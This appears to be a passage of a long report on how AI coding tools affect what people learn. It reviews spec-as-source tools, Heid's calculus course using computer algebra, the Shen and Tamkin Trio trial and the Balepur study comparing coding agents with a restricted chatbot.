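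CodeSpeak aimed for spec-as-source from the beginning. It advertised specifications five to ten times shorter than the code, and compared the change to the move from assembly to C. But it had a separate command for fixing the code when the specification was already right, which a compiler's users never need. In July 2026, Breslav announced in *What's next for CodeSpeak* that the company was retiring the tool, at least for now. Users didn't want to write specifications, and the vast majority had agents generate them. Breslav objected that a specification should record what a human intends. Generated specifications also matter for learning, because someone who accepts one may have delegated the concepts along with the code.

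It is hard to say how detailed a specification has to be. In *All You Need is Specs?* (2026), Drew Breunig describes a software library released with no code, only about 500 lines of description and 125 tests. Its five functions convert between times and phrases such as "3 hours ago". Claude built it on the first attempt in every programming language Breunig tried. Gabriella Gonzalez had less success with Symphony, a program for managing coding agents that OpenAI published with a specification. In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026), Gonzalez reports that Claude Code's version in the language Haskell had several bugs. Even when it ran without error messages, it made no progress on the simple task of creating an empty repository.

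Symphony's specification was a sixth as long as OpenAI's own code, and parts of it were close to code, including a formula for how long to wait between retries. Gonzalez concluded that any specification precise enough to reliably produce a working program must turn into something like code. One attempt in one language is weak evidence for such a general claim. Breunig's functions were also much simpler than Symphony, and they came with tests that Claude could run until everything passed.

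Breunig doesn't recommend the method for complicated software. SQLite, a widely used database, has 51,445 tests, and Breunig wouldn't build on a version that existed only as a specification. If each customer generated their own copy, the copies would have different bugs, so the supplier would struggle to reproduce them, let alone send everyone the same fix, as IBM did with Fortran.

### What tests, types and proofs can guarantee

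A test covers only the cases that somebody thought of. Types, which specify what kind of value each part of a program accepts, apply to every run but usually check much less. If `charge` required a key, a typed language's compiler would reject a program that left it out but accept one that made a new key for each attempt. The shop could also check the program while it is in use, for example by searching every night for orders with two charges, but that would find the 100 customers only after they had been charged twice.

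A machine-checked proof covers every possible input, but it shows only that the code matches the specification. Lahiri describes a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers had rated it "strong", yet a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. The specification also needed to require every shared element to appear in the result.

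Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, designed a language that rules out this kind of gap. People write only specifications, and a model writes the code and the proofs. Before accepting a function, an automatic checker requires a proof that its specification allows exactly one output for each valid input. Their specification for finding the largest number in a list has two constraints:

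```
r in list
for x in list:
    x <= r
```

For the list 3, 7, 5, requiring only that no number in the list exceed `r` would allow `r` to be 7, 8 or 1,000. Also requiring `r` to be in the list leaves only 7. The model's code can find the answer in any way, but the requirements determine what the answer is. People don't need to read the code, and they can throw it away and generate it again. To do this, they must write the requirements in a formal notation instead of English, much as Dijkstra would have advised.

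Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each produced verified versions of three test programs. GPT-6 Astra also produced the language's translator from a 4,088-line specification. While the researchers were drafting that specification, failed proofs exposed four errors in it. Models also drafted the specifications for the three test programs, and the researchers checked those specifications carefully.

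The process is slow and expensive compared with an ordinary compiler. For a data-compression program with an 81-line specification, Claude took 6.3 hours and about $236 of computing at list prices, and GPT-6 Astra took 23 minutes and about $9. The finished programs also differed in speed. On a set of hard Sudoku puzzles, Claude's optimised solver took 0.13 seconds and GPT-6 Astra's took 47.8 seconds. As with a compiler, details that the abstraction is meant to hide still affect the result.

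Djinnlang wouldn't have prevented the shop owner's double charges. It lets people set which requests a program sends and in what order, but Henniger and colleagues have not yet added a way to state rules about the whole sequence, such as never charging an order twice. Any proof of that rule would also have to assume that the payment company honours its keys. An instruction to charge the card, and to charge it again if no reply comes, is unambiguous, but a model could follow it exactly, and prove that it had, and still charge 100 customers twice.

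## A calculus course that taught concepts while computers did the procedures

The records of Fortran's early years cover cost and speed but contain little about what programmers understood. An experiment in mathematics teaching is more relevant. Heid (1988), in *Resequencing Skills and Concepts in Applied Calculus Using the Computer as a Tool*, reported on a course that taught the ideas of calculus first and postponed calculation by hand until the end. Until then, a computer algebra system did the routine work. This software handles formulas as well as numbers, so it can solve an equation or apply the rules of calculus and return an exact formula.

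Suppose a shop that charges p dollars for a mug sells 200 − 2p mugs a week. Its weekly takings are p × (200 − 2p) dollars, or 200p − 2p². The derivative of this formula, 200 − 4p, shows how fast the takings change as the price rises. At a price of $30 the derivative is 80, so charging a dollar more would bring in roughly $80 more a week (exactly $78). At $50 the derivative is zero and the takings reach their peak of $5,000.

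Getting from 200p − 2p² to 200 − 4p is a procedure with fixed rules. A student can do it perfectly without understanding the concepts, which here are what the 80 means and why anyone would look for the price where the derivative is zero.

### Twelve weeks of concepts and three of practice

Heid's two classes had a total of 39 college students, in fields such as business, architecture and the life sciences. For the first 12 weeks, they studied concepts and applications while the software produced the derivatives and graphs. They practised the procedures by hand only in the last three weeks. A comparison class of 100 students practised them for all 15 weeks.

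*Computer Algebra Systems in Calculus Reform*, a review by Murphy last revised in 1999, reports that by the end of the 12 weeks, before the hand practice began, Heid's students did much better than the comparison class on questions about concepts, such as what a derivative means. In interviews, they also explained the ideas more clearly and in more detail.

Everyone then took the same final exam in routine skills, written by the comparison class's teacher. Heid's abstract says the experimental classes did "almost as well", while Murphy says there was no significant difference. Both can be true, because the comparison could have missed a small loss of skill. With 39 people in one group and 100 in the other, it had an 80% chance, the usual standard, of detecting a gap of about half a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. A large loss would probably have been detected.

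This is still a striking result for a fifth of the course time. But the experimental classes took the exam right after their three weeks of practice, while the other class had learned some of the methods months earlier, so we can't tell from the exam which group would have remembered more by the following year.

### What the students still did themselves

The software could differentiate a formula, but the students had to work out which formula a problem about mugs required, decide what to ask the software for, and say what the answer meant. *The Riemann Integral in Calculus* (Thomas and Hong, 1996) says Heid's students used many representations of each concept, learned to reason with them and built their own ways of handling the ideas. The students said the computer helped them concentrate on the problem as a whole.

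So they had 12 weeks of practice at explaining and interpreting, the skills the concept questions tested. The comparison class spent much of that time on procedures. The experiment didn't test giving students the software without changing the rest of the course, and I wouldn't expect that to have the same benefit.

The study also didn't assign students to the classes at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. Heid designed the course, taught it and wrote concept questions for both groups. An enthusiastic teacher can improve a class with or without a computer, and someone who writes both the lessons and the questions may unintentionally favour the same ideas in each.

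Other teachers got broadly similar results, so it is less likely that the results depended on one teacher. Murphy describes a course at Purdue University in which Ed Dubinsky and Keith Schwingendorf taught hand techniques only in the last two weeks of a semester. Their students averaged 75% on the department's skills exam, compared with 69% for the whole department. In the second semester they cut the practice to one week, and their students scored about the same as everyone else.

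Jeanette Palmiter's study of integral calculus found a larger gain in less time. Students who used algebra software took the tests after five weeks, and a conventional class took them after ten. The software group did better on the concepts test, which it took without a computer. It also did better on calculations, but it could use the software for those, so that score doesn't measure skill at calculating by hand. Cheryl Hawker's study found only a slight advantage on concepts. Courses of this kind often also added group work and more writing, either of which could help students understand calculus regardless of the software.

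### Learning the procedure by hand first

The mathematician Bruno Buchberger proposed a different order in *Should Students Learn Integration Rules?* (1990). Integration reverses differentiation. For example, it can recover the distance a car has travelled from its speed at each moment. Students traditionally learn a long list of integration rules, but software can apply them, so it is reasonable to ask whether students should learn them.

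Buchberger's answer is to teach each topic in two phases. In the white-box phase, students learn the theory completely and work through examples of the method in full detail. In the black-box phase, they let the software solve problems of that kind. The phases repeat with each new topic, so the software does only what students have already learned to do. A student might solve equations by hand until the method is familiar, let the software solve them while learning to differentiate, and later let it differentiate while learning to find the best price for a mug.

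Heid's students instead used derivatives for 12 weeks before practising how to find them. Buchberger worried that students taught in this order might lose control of the work and stop understanding it. Some evidence supports this worry. In a later optimisation course that also put concepts first, students came to understand the overall strategy, but some were uneasy about relying on derivatives they couldn't yet check. In another trial, students used software to discover the chain rule, a rule for differentiating one formula nested inside another. They found the pattern but didn't connect it with what a derivative is.

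Buchberger didn't intend the rule for everyone, which narrows the disagreement. In lecture slides from 2016, Buchberger applied it to schools and to students of mathematics and computer science, but allowed a looser approach for people who need mathematics for fields such as architecture or biology. Heid's students were much like this second group. By the same reasoning, a future programmer should write the code by hand first, but a shop owner who only wants a working program may not need to.

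### How procedures help people learn concepts

Both orders assume that a teacher can separate the concept from the procedure. Artigue (2002) objected to that separation in *Learning Mathematics in a CAS Environment*. French researchers had come to see it as a trap in work on algebra software. A technique produces answers, but carrying it out also teaches people about the objects involved. Someone solving 2x + 3 = 11 for the first time subtracts 3 from both sides and has to think about why the two sides stay equal. After enough practice, people "move the 3 across", and many forget the reason. On this view, working by hand teaches most while it is still slow and awkward, which is also when students would most like to have a computer do it.

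Research on younger children suggests that conceptual knowledge and procedural skill build each other. Rittle-Johnson, Siegler and Alibali (2001), in *Developing Conceptual Understanding and Procedural Skill in Mathematics*, studied fifth- and sixth-graders learning decimals. Children who began with a better grasp of the concepts gained more procedural skill, partly because they pictured the problems more accurately. Those who gained more skill also improved more on the concepts. In a second experiment, the researchers varied how much help children got with picturing the problems, and that help improved their procedural skill. The evidence that procedural practice improves concepts is weaker because it is correlational. Children who were learning quickly for some other reason could have improved on both.

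The definitions of procedural fluency and concepts also overlap. Drijvers, Goddijn and Kindt (2011) cite an account of mathematical proficiency that defines procedural fluency as carrying out procedures "flexibly, accurately, efficiently, and appropriately". In this report, the term "concept" includes knowing when a procedure is appropriate.

But practising procedures by hand doesn't guarantee understanding either. Thomas and Hong questioned 47 students aged 16 to 19 who had studied calculus for about a year. One question gave the area under a curve between 1 and 3 as 8.6, then asked for the area between 2 and 4 after the whole curve had moved one unit to the right. The answer is still 8.6 because the curve and the interval moved together. Eight students got it right and 28 wrote nothing. One answered 7.6, apparently because the shifted formula contained "t − 1". The question gave no formula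 to integrate, and two students invented one so that they could use a procedure they knew.

Evidence on calculators covers many more students, though calculators mostly replace arithmetic. A 1986 meta-analysis by Hembree and Dessart combined the results of 79 studies. In every school grade except the fourth, average students who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons ended up with better pencil-and-paper skills. In fourth grade, sustained use seemed to hold those skills back. According to *Teaching and Learning Calculus II with the TI-Navigator System*, the analysis also found that students who learned with calculators tended to enjoy mathematics more.

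The fourth-grade exception is consistent with Buchberger's principle, since nine- and ten-year-olds are often still learning long multiplication and division. It could also be chance, because the analysis covered many grades. The results for the other grades give little reason to think that using a machine in class always weakens the skill it replaces. However, these students still had ordinary lessons, so most of them presumably kept practising by hand.

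### From algebra software to AI-written code

Heid's experiment is good evidence that students can learn a concept before they master the procedure that goes with it. A programming teacher could reasonably try teaching concepts first too, as some courses that allow AI from the start now do. But everyone in the experiment practised by hand before the final exam, so it doesn't show that students can skip the procedure altogether.

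The larger difficulty is that AI can do much more of the work than muMATH, the algebra software that Heid used. If each mug costs the shop $20 to make, the weekly profit is (p − 20) × (200 − 2p), which is highest at a price of $60. The shop then makes $3,200 a week, compared with $3,000 at $50, the price that maximises takings. Algebra software would maximise the formula for either takings or profit, but somebody had to realise that the shop wanted profit. A current AI model can usually read the whole problem, choose the formula, find the price and explain the answer. A student who pastes in the problem therefore skips the work that Heid's students spent 12 weeks practising.

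The limits of 1980s software therefore made students think about what to ask the computer. A teacher who wants the same result with AI has to build that thinking into the assignment, for example by having students choose the method and defend it before the AI writes anything.

Algebra software also answers precisely stated problems, while prompts are often imprecise. *Computer Assisted Proofs and Automated Methods in Mathematics Education* (2023) points out that two packages can still give different answers to the same problem. For a formula whose derivative is x + 1, one might give x²/2 + x and another (x + 1)²/2. These differ by ½, and a student can confirm that both are right by differentiating them. Some packages have made real mistakes, such as cancelling a letter that might be zero, but the rules of algebra also determine whether those answers are correct.

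A correct answer can still mislead someone who doesn't know how the tool presents it. Artigue describes asking eleventh-grade science students to graph x(x + 7) + 9/x on a calculator with algebra software. The standard screen runs from −10 to 10 in each direction, but the curve has turning points at heights of −15, −14.25 and 17. All three are off the screen, and students see little more than a short stretch of falling curve. They had to learn over time to question what the screen showed and choose a better range. The display is a leaky abstraction, much like the grid that a program reads in the wrong order, because it gives no sign that anything is missing.

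Code also differs from a derivative in the decisions it requires. Once the shop owner has chosen the formula for profit, differentiating it involves no further decisions about the business. But when a program charges customers, somebody has to decide what happens if a payment times out. An owner who hands over the writing of that program may never find out that there was a decision to make.

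## The Trio experiment: learning a new library with an AI assistant

Heid planned a whole course around what the software and the students would each do. Working programmers usually get an AI model without such a plan, and learn what they can while trying to finish a job. In January 2026, Shen and Tamkin reported an experiment on this kind of learning. They gave 52 Python programmers two small tasks that needed an unfamiliar library called Trio, let half of them use an AI assistant, and then tested everyone without it. They found that using AI reduced learning. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, a model from Anthropic's competitor OpenAI.

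### What there is to learn in Trio

Trio helps people write concurrent programs in Python. Many programs spend most of their time waiting, for example for a website to reply, and a concurrent program gets on with something else in the meantime. Here a shop's program contacts two suppliers, with `trio.sleep` standing in for the wait:

```
async def ask(supplier, seconds):
    await trio.sleep(seconds)
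    print(supplier, "replied")

async def main():
    async with trio.open_nursery() as nursery:
        nursery.start_soon(ask, "mugs", 2)
        nursery.start_soon(ask, "plates", 3)
    print("all done")

trio.run(main)
```

Waiting for one supplier and then the other would take five seconds. This program takes three, because `start_soon` starts a task without waiting for it to finish. The `async with` line opens what Trio calls a nursery. The program can't leave the nursery until every task in it has ended, so "all done" always comes last. If a task fails, the error passes to the code that opened the nursery. According to Trio's *Tutorial*, such errors disappear in many other frameworks.

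The word `await` marks a place where a task can pause and let another one run. The tutorial warns that everyone forgets it sooner or later. Without it, Python creates an object called a coroutine but never runs it, so the wait doesn't happen. The program continues as if it had worked and prints only a warning that a coroutine "was never awaited". The tutorial had promised never to mention coroutines, but it concedes that implementation details "do leak out a bit" here.

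A task that begins with `start_soon` can't return a result in the usual way. It can put the result in a list, or send it through a memory channel, which is a queue with one end for sending and one for receiving:

```
async def supplier(send):
    async with send:
        for price in [4, 6, 5]:
            await send.send(price)

async def shop(receive):
    async for price in receive:
        print(price)
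```

The line `async with send` closes the channel once the supplier has sent all three prices. Trio's reference manual has a similar program without that line. The program prints every message and then hangs forever, because the receiver gets no signal that the messages have ended. Receivers need such a signal in almost any language, so the need for it is a programming concept, while using `async with` to send it is a detail of Trio.

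### How the trial worked

Shen and Tamkin recruited participants through a crowd-working platform and paid each $150. All had written Python at least weekly for over a year and had tried AI coding tools, but none had used Trio. Anthropic's summary of the trial describes them as "mostly junior", although more than half had been coding for at least seven years. About three-quarters had also used asyncio, a better-known Python library for concurrency, so most already had some idea of what concurrency is and were learning a new way of doing it.

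After a short warm-up without AI, everyone had up to 35 minutes for the two Trio tasks. The first was to write a timer that printed a line every second while other functions ran. The second was to fetch a set of records and handle any that were missing. Both groups got starter code, a brief explanation of the relevant Trio concepts, and web search. The 26 people in the AI group also had a chat assistant that could see their code and would write the complete, correct answer to either task if they asked. The researchers told everyone that a quiz would follow, but also asked them to work as fast as they could.

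The quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points. It covered seven topics, including when to use `await`, how nurseries open and close, how errors travel between tasks, and how to collect results.

Shen and Tamkin ran four pilot studies before the main trial. In the first two, with 146 people in total, between a quarter and a third of those who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even after stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to another platform, where they could check screen recordings. In the third pilot, people worked out quiz answers by scrolling to the code in other questions, so the researchers split the quiz into separate pages. In the fourth, 60% of the people without AI finished both tasks, compared with 90% of those with it. This was largely because the people without AI got stuck on ordinary Python syntax, so the main trial included some syntax hints.

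The fourth pilot also found a very large gap in quiz scores (d = 1.7), but it had only 20 participants. Small pilots often exaggerate effects, so Shen and Tamkin planned the main trial around an effect half that size. They registered the plan and the marking scheme in advance, which made it harder to choose a flattering outcome afterwards.

### The gap in quiz scores

People who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for people who hadn't, according to Anthropic's summary. The effect size was d = 0.738. The p-value of 0.010 means that if AI made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up in about one such experiment in a hundred.

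The published numbers are slightly inconsistent. The paper describes the gap as 17%, which would be about 4.6 points out of 27, but the reported gap of 4.15 points is 15.4%. In a chart in Anthropic's summary, the group without AI scored roughly 65%, which fits the smaller figure, so the true gap is probably nearer 15 percentage points. Readers could also easily mistake "17% lower" for a relative drop, but a fall from 65% to 50% is a relative drop of almost a quarter. None of this affects the statistical test, since a d of 0.738 with 26 people in each group does give a p-value of about 0.010.

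The randomly assigned groups were similar but not identical. On a five-question test of concurrency knowledge, six people in the group without AI got full marks, compared with three in the AI group, but the AI group was a minute and a half faster on the warm-up. Adjusting for warm-up times hardly changed the result (d = 0.725).

The AI group averaged 23 minutes on the tasks and the group without AI averaged 25, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. This is weak evidence that AI doesn't save time, because a trial this size could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. Everyone with AI finished the second task, but four people without it ran out of time at the 35-minute limit, so the averages don't show how long those four would have needed.

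In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke pointed out that half of the AI group retyped code the assistant had written. Nine people typed it out and four mixed typing with pasting. They took about as long as people without AI, while the nine who only pasted were the fastest. The typists did no better on the quiz than the pasters, so typing doesn't seem to be how people learn from writing code.

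### Conceptual, code-reading and debugging questions

The AI group scored lower on the conceptual questions, which is evidence against the idea that people can leave the code to AI and still learn the concepts. The gap was larger on debugging questions and smaller on code reading. One conceptual question was about what happens to a parent task when one of its child tasks fails and nothing handles the error. Shen and Tamkin concluded that using AI had impaired conceptual understanding, code reading and debugging.

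The researchers expected the small gap in code reading because both groups had to read code during the tasks. They link the large gap in debugging to the errors that people without AI had to deal with.

This breakdown was exploratory and wasn't part of the registered plan. The fourteen questions were split among three categories, an average of fewer than five each, and the paper charts the scores without giving the exact figures or testing each gap separately. Another trial could easily put the three gaps in a different order. Still, the breakdown gives no sign that conceptual understanding was unaffected.

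The concepts in the quiz were closely tied to Trio, though. How errors travel between tasks matters in any concurrent program, but it depends on the library. A programmer used to a framework that discards errors could understand concurrency well and still get the question about the failing task wrong. A low score could therefore mean that someone understood concurrency poorly, or only that they hadn't noticed how Trio handles it.

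The quiz also left out code writing, which Shen and Tamkin define as including the choice of the right way to write something. Making that choice is close to knowing when a concept applies. Someone might be able to explain a memory channel but not think to use one.

Finally, nobody had asked the AI group to let the assistant write the code while they studied the concepts. Shen and Tamkin had screen recordings for 25 of the group's 26 participants. Of those 25, 21 asked the assistant to explain something at least once, and 16 asked it for code, including four who asked only for code. The group's average score therefore combines people who delegated everything with people who delegated very little.

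### Six ways of using the assistant

From the recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted the AI users into six patterns, which account for 24 people.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation then comprehension | Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Hybrid code and explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
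| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| AI delegation | Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive AI reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Iterative AI debugging | Repeatedly had the AI check or fix their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The people who delegated everything were the fastest, but they scored 26 percentage points lower than those who asked only conceptual questions and took just two and a half minutes longer. The two people who scored 86% also let the AI write the code, but they then asked questions about it.

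This appears to be the trial's best evidence that people can learn concepts while AI writes the code. The five people in the top two rows did roughly that and averaged about 75%, higher than the group without AI. The seven who asked only conceptual questions came closer to having the AI explain while they wrote the code themselves. But only four people in the whole AI group mostly wrote their own code, so some of those seven apparently copied code too, presumably from examples in the assistant's explanations.

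Five people are too few to draw a conclusion from. Individual scores in the trial had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, so the average of two people will typically be off by about 15 points. The gap between 86% and 65% could easily be luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the difference between the top three rows, where 12 people averaged 69%, and the bottom three, where another 12 averaged 33%. Two groups of 12 chosen at random would almost never differ that much.

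Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned people to have the assistant or not, but those who had it chose how to use it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such trials, distinguishes the tool that researchers assign from the way people divide the work with it. The tool plausibly affects learning by changing that division, but the trials don't directly establish this. People may have asked conceptual questions because they already knew enough about concurrency to manage the rest. Those who stopped asking questions and handed the second task to the assistant may already have been lost or bored.

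The trial shows how such comparisons can mislead. Within each group, people who spent more time actively coding got lower quiz scores, but this doesn't mean that coding is bad for learning. Shen and Tamkin attribute this result to experienced programmers, who spent less time coding and knew more to start with. Prior knowledge could also produce the differences between the six patterns, and Anthropic's summary says that the analysis doesn't establish a causal link.

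An earlier, longer study found a similar contrast. As InfoQ (2026) reports, Jošt, Taneski and Karakatič followed 32 undergraduates for ten weeks as they learned React, a library for building web pages. Students who used AI more for writing and debugging code tended to get lower final grades, while asking for explanations had no significant negative association with grades. These students also chose how to use AI, so those already struggling may have asked for more code.

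Assigning people a way of working would give a clearer answer. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial that did this outside programming, in which people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. The trial had 968 participants and found an improvement of about one standard deviation on most measures. Empathic communication is very different from concurrent programming, but the result shows that AI help can improve a skill when the learner does the practising.

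### Errors people solved alone

Shen and Tamkin think that people without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them. The median number of errors was three without AI and one with it. Twelve people finished both tasks without an error, and only two of them were working without AI.

Many of the errors were typing mistakes, which teach people little about concurrency. Others came from misunderstanding Trio. One was the forgotten `await`. Another comes from writing the first of these lines instead of the second:

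```
nursery.start_soon(ask("mugs", 2))
nursery.start_soon(ask, "mugs", 2)
```

The first line calls `ask` immediately and passes the resulting coroutine to Trio. Trio needs the function itself, so the program stops with an error. To understand why, a programmer has to learn the difference between an async function and the coroutine it produces, which the quiz tested. People who got correct code from the assistant had no such error to make them think about this difference.

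In *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, the blogger jenniferplusplus uses the debugging group as a counterexample. Those four people took the longest and, in the blogger's reading, met the most errors, yet they had the lowest scores. Their results are a good argument against the idea that errors automatically teach people. But Shen and Tamkin attribute the learning to errors that people resolve independently, and these four relied on the assistant to solve their problems. The people who asked only conceptual questions also met many errors, but they fixed them unaided and scored 65%.

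The two people who scored 86% fit the explanation less well. The AI wrote their code, so they probably had few errors to solve, and they may have learned by asking questions instead. The label "iterative AI debugging" can also mislead, because most of the messages from the four people it describes were not debugging queries. They sent between 5 and 15 messages each, at least 20 in all, but Shen and Tamkin counted only nine debugging queries in the entire AI group.

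So the role of errors remains a hypothesis. To test it, researchers could plant the same Trio errors in everyone's code and randomly choose who gets AI help.

### Objections to the trial

jenniferplusplus argues that the trial really compared tools with no tools. The group without AI worked in an unfamiliar browser-based editor, apparently without code completion, which suggests the rest of a name or command as someone types. They also struggled with syntax in the last pilot, and the time limit put them under more stress. These are fair objections to the comparison of speed. They are less convincing as an explanation for the quiz scores, because the people with the worse tools and the greater stress scored higher. Poor tools would have to have helped them learn, perhaps by making them look things up, and that isn't very different from Shen and Tamkin's own explanation.

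The instruction to hurry is a bigger problem. Participants earned the same $150 however much they learned, and probably had no reason to use Trio again. One member of the AI group wrote afterwards, "I feel like I got lazy." Another had wanted to understand Trio better but felt there wasn't time. Someone who expected to maintain the program for a year might use the same assistant differently, so the trial mainly shows what happens when people in a hurry can let an assistant do the work.

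Another critique, SICPers' *Opinionated Read*, objects that a quiz taken within minutes of the task tests recall rather than skill, and that Shen and Tamkin published only sample questions. It also noted that the table of participants didn't add up, and Shen and Tamkin corrected typos in the table in a revision on 1 February. It also suggests that less experienced programmers worked faster with AI without learning less, but this point is much weaker than the others because only four people in the trial had coded for three years or less, two in each group. On average, people without AI scored higher at every level of experience.

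The quiz was immediate, so it doesn't show whether the AI users would later have caught up or fallen further behind. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* included a second test 48 hours later, and the gap between its groups remained.

Goedecke accepts that people learn less from a task when AI does it, but points out that they may get through more tasks. Someone who learns 75% as much from each task would learn the same amount overall by doing a third more tasks. In the trial, full delegation didn't save enough time for that. The full delegators scored 60% as much as the people who worked without AI, and finished in 19.5 minutes instead of 25. They could do about 1.3 times as many tasks in the same number of hours, which would come to about 77% as much learning if learning simply added up. To learn as much as the people without AI, they would have to finish each task in 15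 minutes.

A modern coding agent might well manage that, but people might then learn less from each task. Shen and Tamkin expected people to learn less with agents than with a chat assistant, since they can finish a task without working out what to ask. Balepur and colleagues have since found lower comprehension among agent users than among chatbot users. Goedecke also questions the choice of GPT-4o, which was already dated at the time. A better model would probably have made the AI group faster, but it is less clear that it would have changed the quiz scores, because GPT-4o could already write complete solutions to both tasks.

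### Finding bugs in code written with and without AI

A later experiment deals with one weakness of the Trio trial by having the same people write code with and without an assistant. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), 35 students, academics and professional developers wrote one short piece of Java by hand and another with a chat assistant. For a third task, they only read the description. The researchers then planted bugs in both pieces of code and in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participants to find them without help.

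| Code | Share of bugs found | Average time searching |
|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with AI | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

People therefore knew their AI-assisted code less well than code they had written themselves, but considerably better than a stranger's. The disadvantage was also small in this case. Writing with AI took about 14 and a half minutes on average, compared with almost 25 by hand, so people saved about ten minutes but later took half a minute longer and missed a few more bugs. Each task involved only a single method (a named block of code), and several participants expected the difference in understanding to grow with the size of the program.

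This study tested knowledge of particular code instead of a new library's concepts, so it isn't a replication of the Trio trial. Memory explains part of the difference. People said they found 59% of the bugs in their handwritten code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the code they had produced with AI. Remembering the original code is knowledge of the implementation, which people who defend delegating coding to AI are willing to lose.

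Two of its findings do resemble those of Shen and Tamkin. Five participants said mistakes they had made while programming later helped them find bugs, because they knew where to look. People who used more of the assistant's code, or pasted more of the task description into their prompts, took longer to find each bug. But they chose to work that way, as the Trio participants did, so it may not be what slowed them down.

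Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues in which 21 people showed no major difference in comprehension with and without AI. An experiment that small could miss a gap as large as the one in the Trio trial. Alakmeh and colleagues also found that people who let the AI direct the work performed well only while they had it, and struggled when they had to apply what they'd learned to something new.

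## Building a web game with a coding agent or with a chatbot

The programmers in the Trio trial used a chat assistant, so even those who delegated everything had to move the code into their program themselves. A coding agent removes that step. In July 2026, Balepur and colleagues reported an experiment in which 54 computer science students built a small web game. Half used an agent that edited their files, and half used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent users built better games in less time but knew less about their own code afterwards.

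### The game and the two tools

The game, zic-zac-zoe, is a variant of tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. Players place two symbols per turn and win by filling a whole row or column, but not a diagonal. The page also had to be centred and show whose turn it was or who had won. Students had 50 minutes and worked in three files: HTML for the page's structure, CSS for its appearance and JavaScript for the game's logic.

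The researchers assigned the tools at random, and both ran on GPT-4.1. The agent proposed edits to the student's files, which the student could accept or reject, and then summarised the changes. The chatbot couldn't see the files. It explained syntax and gave generic examples of at most five lines, and it was instructed to refuse to write parts of the game. Five students tried to get it to write them anyway.

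Ordinary chat assistants are much less restricted than this chatbot. The one in the Trio trial would write a complete solution on request, whereas people using this chatbot had to write most of the game themselves. The experiment therefore mainly compares delegating code with writing it, and is weaker evidence about how agents compare with chat assistants. The researchers chose a limited chatbot over no AI partly because people assigned to work without AI often use it anyway, as happened in the Trio pilots.

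The students had been coding for more than five years on average. The two groups did about equally well on a 12-question quiz about web programming, which the researchers used to measure background knowledge. The researchers didn't tell anyone to expect questions about the code or a second task.

### Twelve questions about their own code

After handing in the game, each student answered 12 questions without seeing the code, apart from any snippets in the questions. Everyone's code was different, so a language model adapted the questions to each student's files. The researchers checked samples and found the answers almost always valid.

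Six questions tested recall. Three asked which names appeared in the student's code, and the other three each showed two snippets that did the same job and asked which one was the student's. For example, a program can draw the board by going through the rows and columns, or by going through one list of all 25 squares and working out each one's row and column. Both methods draw the same board, so a student has to remember the code to know which one it uses.

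The other six tested reasoning about a snippet on the screen. Three asked what it was for, and three asked what would happen if someone changed it in a particular way.

| Question type | Agent users | Chatbot users | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick out names that appear in your code | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Recognise which of two snippets is yours | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| Say what a snippet is for | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
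| Say what a change would do | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

Averaged across the four types, agent users scored about 67% and chatbot users 84%. Balepur and colleagues report an overall difference of more than 0.80 standard deviations. With a difference of 0.80, a randomly chosen chatbot user would outscore a randomly chosen agent user about 71% of the time.

The largest gap was in recognising snippets of their own code. Agent users got 59% of these questions right, and guessing would get 50%, so many of them had little idea which code was theirs. But this only measures knowledge of the implementation. Agent users also had more code to remember, with an average of 125 lines of JavaScript compared with 83 for chatbot users, and had spent less time on it.

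The gap on purpose questions is harder to dismiss, because someone who can't say what a function does while looking at it will struggle to judge whether an agent has changed it correctly.

Agent users still scored lower on comprehension when the researchers accounted for the quality of the first game in a regression, a statistical model that predicts one score from several others. They checked this because chatbot users' games were less complete, which could have led to easier questions. Background knowledge and the choice of tool together accounted for about 40% of the variation in comprehension, and adding the quality of the first game raised that only to 42%.

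Students who knew more about web programming understood their code better with either tool. They also built better games with the chatbot. With the agent, students with weak and strong backgrounds built games of similar quality, so a teacher who marked only the games would have trouble telling these students apart. These findings give some support for learning concepts before delegating, although the background quiz also tested syntax and code writing.

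### Questions about what a change would do

Agent users showed no clear deficit on the change questions. One of these questions involved a line like this, which marks the place on the page where the game shows whose turn it is:

```
<p id="status"></p>
```

The JavaScript finds that place by its name:

```
document.getElementById("status")
```

The question was what would happen if someone renamed it `game-status` in the HTML and changed nothing else. The JavaScript would no longer find it, so the message would never update.

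Balepur and colleagues suggest that the change questions may have been too easy, or that agent users still understood how the website behaved even if they didn't know the code. The first explanation doesn't fit the scores very well, because both groups got about a quarter of the answers wrong and chatbot users did worse on these questions than on the purpose questions.

Participants may also have been able to answer without knowing their own program. Anyone who understands how JavaScript finds part of a page can answer the question about `game-status`, whoever wrote the code. Both groups could have scored the same because they arrived with the same knowledge. But the purpose questions also came with a snippet, and agent users did worse on those, so this can't be the whole explanation.

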